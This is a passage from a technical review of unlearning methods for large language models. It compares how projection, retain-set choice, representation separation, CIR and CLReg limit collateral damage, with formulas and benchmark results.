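The gradient includes the retain loss, so training on the retain set can repair damage only in the remaining directions. The basis takes little memory to store, and the old forget sets are no longer needed.

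Belieni and colleagues prove that the protection is exact under ideal conditions. If training changes only linear weights and every later update is zero on the protected space, the model's output never changes again on an example whose input to every layer lies in that space, however many or large the updates are. Because the input tokens are the same, the first layer receives the same input and gives the same output, and the same then holds for each later operation.

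The experiments do not meet these conditions, so later updates can still alter earlier deletions. COP keeps at most 256 directions per layer and request, which discards part of the activations. Adam and weight decay act after the projection and can push the step back into the protected space. Training also changes the embeddings and normalisation weights, which COP does not project. A paraphrase of a forgotten question may produce activations outside the protected space, and low-precision arithmetic adds small errors.

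The permitted directions also run out. If each request protects 256 new directions, a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left after eight requests, and no further update could change it. Forgetting can fail sooner if a new forget set's activations already lie in the protected space, because the projected gradient is then zero. Protecting fewer directions per request postpones this but weakens the protection.

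The TOFU test had five unlearning requests, each covering two authors. The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model had a utility of 0.667 and an extraction strength of 0.89 on all ten authors.

| Forget loss | Utility after request 1, without and with COP | Utility after request 5, without and with COP | Extraction strength at the end, without and with COP |
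|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641, 0.641 | 0.224, 0.566 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.658, 0.614 | 0.456, 0.571 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.613, 0.614 | 0.554, 0.600 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| "I don't know" | 0.634, 0.635 | 0.056, 0.477 | 0.07, 0.11 |

COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so it cannot reduce the collateral loss from a single deletion. By the fifth request, it had prevented most of the further loss both with gradient ascent and with training towards "I don't know", though forgetting was slightly weaker. The benefit for general utility is somewhat surprising, since COP builds its basis without using activations from retained data. Questions about forgotten and retained authors presumably share much ordinary language, so protecting the activations for one group also partly protects those for the other.

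On RWKU, with five unlearning requests, each covering four famous people, final utility rose from 0.620 to 0.720 with SimNPO and from 0.366 to 0.485 with gradient ascent. It barely changed with NPO (0.603 and 0.605). Most of these scores exceed the original model's 0.497 because the retain set contained the questions used to measure utility, so the scores partly reflect training on the test questions.

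Belieni and colleagues also report that NPO forgot considerably more on RWKU with COP, but the gap already existed after the first request, when word overlap on the forget set was 0.28 without COP and 0.04 with it. The projection was not yet active, so the gap must come from the different training settings they selected for the two versions. Pairs that start with similar scores, such as those for SimNPO and gradient ascent, are better evidence, though each comes from a single run.

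## Which examples to protect

Most regularisers protect other knowledge only as far as their retain examples represent it. The full training data would cover everything, but developers rarely release it, and running all of it through the model for each deletion would take too much compute. Whoever runs the unlearning therefore has to pick a few hundred or a few thousand examples to represent the rest.

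General text, such as Wikipedia passages or web pages, is the easiest to get, but it mostly covers knowledge that unlearning is unlikely to damage. Peleg and colleagues removed knowledge of the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a retain set with no general-knowledge questions. With five of the six methods they tried, the model still scored within two points of its original 86% on such questions. The sixth, gradient difference, lowered the score to 64%.

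Text from the target's own field covers more of the knowledge at risk, but it can undo the forgetting, as harmless biology papers did with RMU. Close neighbours are single facts closely related to the target, such as the date of Challenger's first flight. They show what to keep more precisely than a whole paper does, but someone has to find or write them.

### The retain set marks the boundary

Suppose the forget set contains questions about the Challenger disaster, and the retain set contains questions about other shuttles and other accidents. A model that refuses every question about Challenger fits this training data just as well as one that refuses only questions about the disaster. To rule out the wider refusal, the retain set must also include questions about Challenger that don't concern the disaster. Peleg and colleagues therefore treat the choice of examples as a problem of generalisation,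 in which the model is trained on a few examples on each side of a boundary and has to place new questions on the correct side.

Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics, including the Salem witch trials and Steve Jobs's illness. Its test questions vary in how they resemble the target. Some ask about the same subject or about increasingly distant ones. Others copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share only a word with the target, such as questions about Challenger Deep.

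The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the retain set covered only the nearby topics. JensUn++, the paper's own method, trains the model to refuse forget questions and keeps its outputs on retain questions close to the original ones.

| Method | Same shuttle, other facts | Nearby topics | Distant topics | Same question form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
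| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 |

All six methods, including the two left out of the table, did the most damage to other facts about the shuttle. Only about 25 questions test these facts, and the original model answered 11 of them correctly, but the pattern was the same for every method.

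The full SUITE training data adds retained facts about the shuttle, questions with the same form, questions with a shared word, and general knowledge, for 425 to 450 retain questions per topic. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format, so the model cannot use the format to tell them apart. With this data, the model trained with gradient difference answered 45.2% of all retain questions instead of 23.8%, close to the original 51.1%. It also forgot more, since the share of target facts that at least one question could still draw out fell from 16% to 4%.

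The same change in data barely affected NPO's retention (40.8% to 39.8%) but cut the recoverable facts from 96% to 12%. With RMU, every fact was still recoverable. NPO's better forgetting can't be attributed to the retain set alone, because the new data also contained more kinds of forget question.

Even the full data left the closest facts exposed. In another test, Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another, then asked new questions about the same subjects and about distant topics that the retain set had left out entirely:

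| Method | Same subject, other facts | Distant topics absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 57.2 |
| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 45.4 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 54.6 |

Protection generalised better to distant topics that the model had never trained on than to new questions about the subject itself.

### Questions with the same sentence structure

Subject is not the only way in which a retained question can resemble the target. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 150 questions and answers about ten famous people, then compared the damage to three groups of neighbours:

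- **Linked people:** 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's page.
- **Same profession:** 150 questions about other people in the targets' lines of work.
- **Same structure:** 212 questions built like a forget question but about someone or something else.

To measure how similar two questions were in structure, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the edits needed to turn one masked question into the other, divided that number by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. Questions that scored at least 0.75 counted as having the same structure. For example, "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" are identical after masking, so they score 1. The other two groups contained only questions that scored 0.4 or less against the forget set.

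The table gives the share of performance that each group lost without a retain set. Performance is the average of four scores, including word overlap with the correct answer and the probability of that answer. Chang and Lee tuned the methods to similar forgetting strength.

| Forget loss | Linked people | Same profession | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
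| "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Preference for refusal | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions with the same structure lost the most under every method and in all eight combinations of learning rate and training length that the paper lists. Chang and Lee write that these questions also lost the most on TOFU, but their table of scores shows the reverse. For example, with gradient ascent, same-structure questions lost 35%, while questions about other authors lost 42%. Either the columns are swapped or the result did not carry over to TOFU. Each of these TOFU groups has only 34 questions.

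It is also unclear whether structure itself causes the harm. Two questions of the form "When was X born?" have the same wording and also ask for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the test questions, the same-structure group still lost 2 to 9 percentage points more than questions with a different structure. Paraphrasing changes the wording but not the kind of fact, so the kind of fact may explain much of the effect.

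### Which neighbours make the best retain set

Chang and Lee then used each group in turn as the retain set, with replay or a KL penalty. The table shows losses calculated from their scores and averaged over the four methods.

| Retain set | Regulariser | Loss, linked people | Loss, same profession | Loss, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58% | 57% | 66% |
| Linked people | Replay | 50% | 50% | 61% |
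| Same profession | Replay | 57% | 55% | 62% |
| Same structure | Replay | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Linked people | KL | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Same profession | KL | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Same structure | KL | 54% | 54% | 58% |

With the KL penalty, same-structure questions were the best retain set for all three groups. With replay, they were clearly best for their own group and about as good as the alternatives for the other two, though a retain set of linked people protected that group slightly better. The 47% may make the method look better than it is, because the paper does not mention holding back separate test questions. The results for the other groups don't have this problem.

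Every group lost about half of its performance whichever retain set was used. With a KL penalty on linked people or on people in the same profession, performance on those groups was slightly worse than with no retain set. The paper's KL formula puts the updated model first, and a penalty in that order protects less well once the model is heavily damaged.

These results come from models with at most eight billion weights and short questions about famous people. Chang and Lee did not study hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text. The advice to match sentence structure may not apply to a forget set made of biology papers or a novel, because such a set has no repeated question form for harmless examples to share.

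### Choosing neighbours by their activations

A third approach avoids deciding in advance what kind of similarity matters. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues proposed adaptive neighbourhood sampling, which draws retain examples more often when their activations lie close to those of the forget set. It needs one pass over the retain set before unlearning:

1. Compute the average activation vector $\mu_f$ of the forget set and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_f$, which describes how the forget activations vary around that average.
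2. Measure the distance of each retain example's activation $h$ from the forget set as $\sqrt{(h-\mu_f)^\top\Sigma_f^{-1}(h-\mu_f)}$. This Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation for less in directions where forget examples themselves vary widely.
3. Rank the retain examples from nearest to farthest.
4. Draw each example with a probability proportional to its weight:

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

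Here $N$ is the number of retain examples, $\alpha$ is the share that gets extra weight and $\beta$ is the size of the boost. With 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the nearest example has a weight of almost 4, the fiftieth has 2.5, and everything beyond the hundredth has 1. The nearest 100 examples then make up about 22% of the draws. The activations move little during unlearning, by 1.1% in average distance, so the ranking does not need updating.

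Xu and colleagues tested weighted sampling on RWKU as part of a larger reinforcement learning method, which rewards the model for refusing forget questions and for answering retain questions with facts. The table compares uniform and weighted sampling, with the rest of the method unchanged. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

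| Algorithm | Sampling | Targets | Under attack | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO | Uniform | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO | Weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Uniform | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | Weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Weighted sampling recovered about six points on neighbouring knowledge with almost the same average forgetting. Prompts designed to extract the targets worked better afterwards, so some of the forgetting was less secure. Neighbouring knowledge was still 16 to 20 points below its original level. The ablation compares weighted sampling only with uniform sampling, so it does not show whether choosing neighbours by structure or subject would have worked as well.

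### Structure, subject or activations

The results for structure and subject seem to conflict. Same-structure questions were damaged most in Chang and Lee's main test, but in SUITE they were damaged much less than other facts about the shuttle. The difference between the forget sets probably explains this. The forget gradient is an average over examples, so whatever the examples have in common adds up, while their differences partly cancel. The ten people in Chang and Lee's forget set come from different professions and have little in common except the questions asked about them. The 25 facts in SUITE's Challenger set all concern one event. If this explanation is right, the best predictor of damage depends on what the forget examples share. It would also fit the TOFU scores, because that forget set covers only two authors.

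Activations reflect both wording and subject, so the distance between them could predict loss in either case. That makes it the most promising general predictor, but there is still little evidence for it. Xu and colleagues found that nearer examples lost more, but they chose the Mahalanobis distance because it best separated forget examples from retain examples, which is a different task from predicting which retain examples will be harmed. None of these papers compares all three predictors on the same questions. Until someone does, a retain set that mixes several kinds of neighbour, as SUITE's does, is safer than one built on a single kind.

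### Weighting the forget examples

Closeness can also guide how hard to push on each forget example. A retrained model would still answer some forget questions fairly well from related material, so driving all of them down equally overshoots on those. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning*, propose a method called EAGLE-PC that pushes less on forget examples entangled with the retain set. It averages the embeddings of all retain examples into one vector and takes the cosine $c_i$ between that vector and each forget example. The weight on example $i$ is then

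$$w_i = \frac{\exp(k\,e^{-c_i})}{\sum_j \exp(k\,e^{-c_j})}$$

where $k$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $k=5$, two forget examples with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

Cosine similarity to the average retained example is a crude measure of entanglement. Suppose the retain set has two examples, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with an average of $(0.5,0.5)$. A forget example at $(1,0)$ is identical to a retained example but has a cosine of only 0.71 with the average. A forget example at $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 1, although it matches neither retained example. EAGLE-PC would unlearn the first more strongly, even though forgetting it carries a greater risk of collateral loss.

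The second part of the method, the proxy constraint, limits how far forgetting goes. For each forget question, GPT-4o writes the kind of plausible answer that a model without the knowledge might invent. A penalty is meant to keep the loss on the true answer from rising far above the loss on the invented one.

The next table shows how EAGLE-PC affects NPO with replay in models with seven billion weights. All scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

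| Test | Target, without and with | Target, retrained | Retained, without and with | Retained, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% of authors | 45.6, 30.2 | 39.3 | 56.8, 79.3 | 98.1 |
| TOFU, 10% of authors | 44.9, 27.4 | 39.8 | 48.2, 72.7 | 98.2 |
| MUSE news | 37.1, 51.1 | 33.1 | 37.5, 46.4 | 55.0 |
| MUSE books | 26.4, 14.8 | 28.9 | 43.9, 33.9 | 74.5 |

On TOFU, the model forgot more of the target data and retained much more of its other knowledge. On MUSE, forgetting and retention each improved only when the other got worse. Retention improved on the news data because forgetting weakened, and fell on the books data as forgetting increased.

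The constraint seems to provide most of the protection. When Liu and colleagues added the weights alone to gradient difference on TOFU, the loss on the forget set moved closer to the retrained model's, but the loss on the retain set rose. Adding the constraint alone lowered the retain loss. When plain gradient ascent was used to forget 10% of the authors, adding the weights alone raised general usefulness only from 0.39 to 0.41.

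### When the prompt supplies the forgotten fact

The prompts closest to the forget set are the forget questions with the answer supplied in the context. For example, a user might paste in personal records that a model has unlearned and ask a question about them. The model should still be able to answer from the pasted text, though it should not recall the records without it.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this with 5% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. They put each question to the unlearned model twice, once alone and once with a passage containing the answer. Six unlearning methods all reduced the model's ability to use the passage. After unlearning with RMU, a model with two billion parameters repeated a meaningless syllable even though the answer was in the prompt. Ordinary retain sets contain no prompts with such passages, so training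 does nothing to prevent this damage.

Their remedy adds these prompts to the protected examples. When a forget question is given with its passage, a KL term keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. The forget loss still applies to the question without the passage. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, assigned by another language model.

| Model | Method | Question alone, without and with the term | Question and passage, without and with the term |
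|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | NPO | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B | UNDIAL | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.97, 0.98 |

The added term restored nearly all of the lost ability, and general usefulness changed by at most 0.03. The recovery with RMU shows that a regulariser can train a model to distinguish two very similar prompts when training includes examples of both. One drawback was that models trained with NPO recalled slightly more of the target when the term was added. Scores were lower on longer passages and passages with conflicting statements, but models trained with the added term still did much better than those without it.

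Peng and colleagues limit their argument to content that a user may legitimately supply, such as a book chapter or the user's own records. For hazardous knowledge, a developer might prefer a model that cannot work with the material even when someone provides it, and would then leave prompts that contain it out of the retain set.

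## Shared representations as a cause of damage

A better retain set changes what training protects, but unlearning still starts from the internal structure that pretraining produced. If a model uses the same activations or weights for the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep, changing one tends to affect the other. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, call this sharing entanglement and have long suspected that it causes collateral loss. The dot-product rule gives a reason to expect this. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test of this.

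### Why earlier evidence was indirect

An unlearning result depends on the model, the data and the algorithm. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies of entanglement always kept the model fixed. Kairan Zhao and colleagues varied the data in 2024 and found that forget sets more entangled with the retain set were harder to unlearn. Others varied the algorithm by adding a step meant to avoid or reduce entanglement, as *CLUE* does, and reported that unlearning improved.

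Both designs leave other explanations open. A forget set that overlaps more with the retain set also contains different examples, which the model may have memorised more deeply. An extra step in the algorithm may help for reasons unrelated to entanglement, for instance because it adds training on the forget set. A direct test has to keep the data and the algorithm fixed and use models that differ in how much structure the two kinds of knowledge share.

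### Selective gradient masking

To make such models, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a pretraining method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed for removing dangerous capabilities. It reserves a small part of every layer for one subject. In this case the subject was biology, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

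- **Biology articles:** the whole network makes the prediction, but the update changes only the reserved weights.
- **A random tenth of all other articles:** the reserved weights are zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them. The update changes only the rest.
- **The remaining articles:** training is ordinary and can change every weight.

The separation can hold even though many articles in the last group mention biology without carrying the label. Once it has begun, unlabelled text about the target still mostly updates the reserved weights, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and set the reserved weights to zero after training. The model then predicted Spanish about as well as an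 ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

Shilov and colleagues removed the target by deleting the weights reserved for it. Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved weights and used the method only to control how separate biology was from everything else.

### Six models with graded separation

The experiment used six models, each with 254 million weights, trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. The models differed in how much of the training used masking: none, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of it. The masked steps always came last. Scattering them through training would have produced a lot of separation even with only 20% masking, because of absorption.

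To measure the separation, they averaged each test passage's final-layer activations over its tokens and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. One of their three measures, the variance entanglement score, divides the spread within the groups by the distance between them:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_f^2}{\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f-\mu\|^2}$$

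Here $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the average squared distances of the retain and forget vectors from their own averages $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. If the retain values are 0 and 2 and the forget values are 2 and 4, the score is 1. Moving the forget values to 4 and 6 lowers the score to 0.25. The other two measures, maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance, compare the whole distributions and increase as the distributions move apart.

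All three measures showed more separation with more masking. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to an even scale. Biology also moved away from its adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment), about two thirds as much as from unrelated ones. Training had treated the adjacent and unrelated subjects alike, so Wybitul and colleagues compared them as a control. These two groups also moved apart, probably because the adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology moved from the unrelated subjects.

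### Damage at equal forgetting

Every model then went through three unlearning methods, none of which used information about how the model was trained. Weighted gradient ascent is gradient difference that gives less weight to tokens that are already unlikely. The other two are RMU and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on retain text while moving the model's weights away from their starting values.

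Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method, with five runs of each, and found the least damage to retained capabilities at each level of forgetting. They measured both damage and forgetting as the rise in loss from the model's own starting point. The table compares the most entangled model with the most separated ones when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of a correct biology token had dropped by about a third.

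| Method | Extra damage to unrelated subjects | Extra damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times, errors overlap | Same order, errors overlap |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest evidence, because its results fall into the same two clusters as the separation measures. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained capabilities as weight divergence, and the model with 20% masking did as well as the separated ones. A fourfold difference matters less in practice when the damage is this small.

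The result for adjacent subjects matters most for regularisation. Unlearning damaged performance on them more than on unrelated subjects, and no method trained on adjacent text during unlearning. Yet weighted gradient ascent did only about a quarter as much damage to adjacent subjects when the model's representations were more separated, even without retain examples to protect them.

The models are far smaller than those in use, and the experiment covers one target subject with one pretrained model per level of masking. Masking may also change things other than entanglement. For instance, it concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, and the six models had different losses before unlearning, so raising the loss by 0.4 may be harder for some than for others. But the data and the unlearning algorithms were the same throughout, which rules out the main alternative explanations for the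 earlier findings.

### How the training text shapes later unlearning

How a text presents the same facts can have a similar effect. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, varying only the wording and arrangement. They made each model forget some of the facts and plotted its knowledge of the facts it was meant to keep against its knowledge of those it was meant to forget during unlearning. The score is the area under that curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher scores are better.

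| Training text | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, gradient difference | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Three versions of each forget fact | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Three versions of each retain fact | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Three versions of every fact | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mixed paragraphs, single facts to forget | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
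| Mixed paragraphs, whole people to forget | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with a sentence per fact | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Paraphrasing the forget facts made them harder to remove without other losses. Paraphrasing the retain facts helped a good deal on Gemma but hardly at all on Llama in these runs. Using three versions of a fact also triples its training examples, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition.

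The arrangement of facts had a larger effect. In the mixed paragraphs, one passage summarised everything about a person, and unlearning had to remove one or a few facts from it. Gradient ascent destroyed retained facts about as fast as the targets. When each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph, the score for the same target facts rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on Llama. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Forgetting everything about a person was also easier than forgetting single facts, but those two cases used different forget sets.

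Wu and colleagues suggest that mixed paragraphs lead the model to store all the facts under the person's name, which makes them hard to separate later, but they did not test this. All the models learned the facts in fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether the arrangement of text has as much influence in pretraining.

### Removing common components from the update

Someone unlearning an existing model can no longer choose its training text, but can design the update to avoid some of the shared representations. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, first compared the updates that unlearn single facts. In a Llama model with one billion weights, the update for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid and Spain, but around 0.08 with updates for more distant facts.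 An update can make the answer "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's representation of what a capital is, which the model also needs to answer the question about Spain.

The update explains how this happens. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of the activation $a$ that enters the matrix and the gradient $g$ that arrives at its output. To first order, unlearning fact 1 therefore affects fact 2 in proportion to

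$$(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

Suppose the activations for France and Spain are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number represents what all questions about capitals share. Their dot product is 9, nearly as large as the 10 that France's activation has with itself. Removing the first number from France's activation before the update reduces the effect on Spain from 9 to 0, but it also reduces the effect on France from 10 to 1, so forgetting is ten times slower at the same learning rate.

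CIR, short for collapse of irrelevant representations, does this for every feed-forward module it trains:

1. Run the forget text through the model and store the activations that enter the module and the gradients that arrive at its output.
2. Compute the average of each and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. Remove the average direction and the first 24 components from every activation, and the average direction and the first 36 from every gradient.
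4. Compute the weight update from what is left, and recalculate the components after each pass over the data.

Null-space projection protects the directions used by the retain text. CIR instead removes directions that are common within the forget text, on the assumption that what many hazardous facts share is not specific to any of them. Sondej and Yang warn that this assumption fits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear in the common directions.

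They also found that filtering single weights, as SAGO does, is less precise than filtering whole rows and columns, which correspond to entries of the gradients and activations. In the example about France, they used the fact about Italy to predict which changes would harm the fact about Spain. With single weights filtered, the harm to the fact about Spain was still 33% as large as the forgetting of a paraphrase about France. With rows and columns filtered, it was 5% as large.

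In the main test, unlearning stopped once the model's loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. Gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts activations on harmful text, lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one point under that limit, so Sondej and Yang raised it to 3% for these two methods. They then fine-tuned each model on other facts from the same field to see how much knowledge returned. In the abstract, they report that CIR reduced accuracy over 30 times more than the best baseline did, while in the results section they report 80 times for biology and 30 for cybersecurity. These ratios are large mostly because the baselines achieved so little, since a factor of 80 is possible only if the best baseline cut accuracy by about one point or less.

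A comparison from the tuning runs is more informative, because both settings used the same forget loss and the same 0.5% limit on Wikitext, with no retain training. After the attack, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone and 43.7% when CIR removed the common components first. Replacing the Circuit Breakers loss with one that acts directly on the feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy to 37.4%.

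CIR's stopping rule guarantees that it preserves the average loss on general text, but an average can hide local damage. Doubling the loss on one typical token in a thousand would raise this average by only 0.1%. Facts like the one about Spain are most at risk, and an average over Wikitext hardly tests them.

### Pushing forget features away

CIR works around the shared structure, whereas CLReg tries to change it during unlearning. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a third term to the usual forget and retain losses. It represents each example by its average activation at the last layer, scaled to length 1. Let $f$ be the vector for a forget question, $f^+$ the vector for a paraphrase of it and $r$ the vector for a retain example. One version of the loss is

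$$-2\tau\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f\cdot f^+ - f\cdot r}{\tau}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs of forget and retain examples in the batch. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. With $\tau = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the retain example gives a loss of 0.60. If the similarity to the retain example falls to zero, the loss falls to 0.15. Training therefore gathers the forget examples together and moves them away from the retain examples.

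The table shows the effect on retained knowledge and the target, each scored from 0 to 1. The target column measures word overlap with the correct answers. The retained column gives general utility for TOFU, on a model with eight billion weights, and word overlap for MUSE.

| Test | Forget loss | Target, without and with CLReg | Retained, without and with CLReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | SimNPO | 0.40, 0.11 | 0.67, 0.70 |
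| TOFU | Gradient difference | 0.28, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.67 |
| MUSE books | SimNPO | 0.34, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| MUSE news | SimNPO | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.48, 0.42 |
| MUSE news | NPO | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.47 |

With SimNPO on TOFU, the model forgot much more and its utility still rose slightly. With gradient difference, utility rose more but the model forgot less. On the news articles, CLReg cut SimNPO's entanglement score from 92 to 11, but retained knowledge fell by about an eighth as forgetting increased. This contradicts Tang and Khanna's claim that CLReg does not degrade retained utility.

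SimNPO with CLReg scored about the same as SimNPO alone on 13 measures of general ability, including mathematics, programming and common sense. Where the standard error was known, the scores differed by no more than 1.2 standard errors. Answers to questions about the material to be forgotten became less coherent at the default strength, but not when the CLReg term had a weight of 0.3.

Tang and Khanna tested whether separation itself helps by training a model for five passes with only the retain loss and the CLReg term, then removing the term and running ordinary unlearning for ten passes. With SimNPO, this two-stage method scored 0.77 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.73 for fifteen passes of SimNPO alone. But the first stage had already cut the share of forget answers that the model could complete word for word from 0.89 to 0.43. Much of the forgetting was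 therefore done before the second stage began, so the test does not isolate the effect of separation.

CLReg also reduced the damage from repeated deletions. Over four deletion requests on the news articles, SimNPO's retained knowledge score fell from 0.48 after the first request to 0.30 after the last, while CLReg's fell only from 0.42 to 0.41. Part of that difference is the usual trade-off between forgetting and retention, since forgetting grew stronger with SimNPO and weaker with CLReg.

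### Separation before the target is known

Regularisers can steer an update towards whatever is specific to the target, and CLReg can move some activations apart, but both are limited by the representations learned in pretraining, which differ between models. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same method with the same retain text did four times as much damage to one model as to another. A regulariser that performs well on one model may therefore do much worse on another that has learned the same facts.

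Creating the separation during pretraining requires choosing the target before training starts. Selective gradient masking needs labels for the target text. It also slowed learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6% in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia runs. Absorption makes the method tolerant of missing labels, but someone still has to choose a target such as biology in advance. This is feasible for hazardous fields that a developer can list, but not for most personal deletion requests. Wu and colleagues give the example of celebrities, some of whom may want a model to lose the family details on their Wikipedia pages while others are happy for it to keep them.

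A developer who knows the target in advance could also filter the text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues found that masking followed by deletion removed more biology than filtering did at the same level of general performance, because filtering misses biology in articles with other labels. However, the resulting model had higher loss on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained without the biology articles, though lower loss than a model trained without the adjacent subjects as well.

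Writing several versions of each fact and giving each fact its own sentence are changes to the training text that can be made without knowing the unlearning target, because they apply to every fact. In the fine-tuning experiments, writing several versions brought small to moderate gains, and giving each fact its own sentence undid much of the harm from mixed paragraphs. Nobody has yet tested either change on a pretraining corpus, where rewriting the text would be a far larger task.

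## What protection costs in forgetting strength

When a model uses the same structure for the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep, stronger protection usually means weaker forgetting. How much a given amount of protection weakens forgetting depends on the method, and a single training run isn't enough to measure this.

### Comparing methods along a curve

A trade-off curve shows how much protection weakens forgetting over a range of settings. Researchers train the same model several times with one method, changing only the retain weight or the learning rate. They then plot each run's score on the target against its score on retained knowledge. The runs that no other run beats on both scores form the Pareto front. To compare two methods fairly, researchers read the retained score off each curve at the same level of forgetting.

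The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of questions that a model still answers after unlearning with two imaginary methods.

| Retain weight | A, target | A, retained | B, target | B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 30 | 62 | 30 | 56 |
| High | 50 | 68 | 50 | 64 |

A keeps more retained knowledge than B at every level of forgetting. But if a paper runs A at the low weight and B at the high one, B seems to protect 14 points more, only because the model trained with B still answers half of the target questions. Real curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on how much the model has to forget.

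### Sweeps on little-known facts

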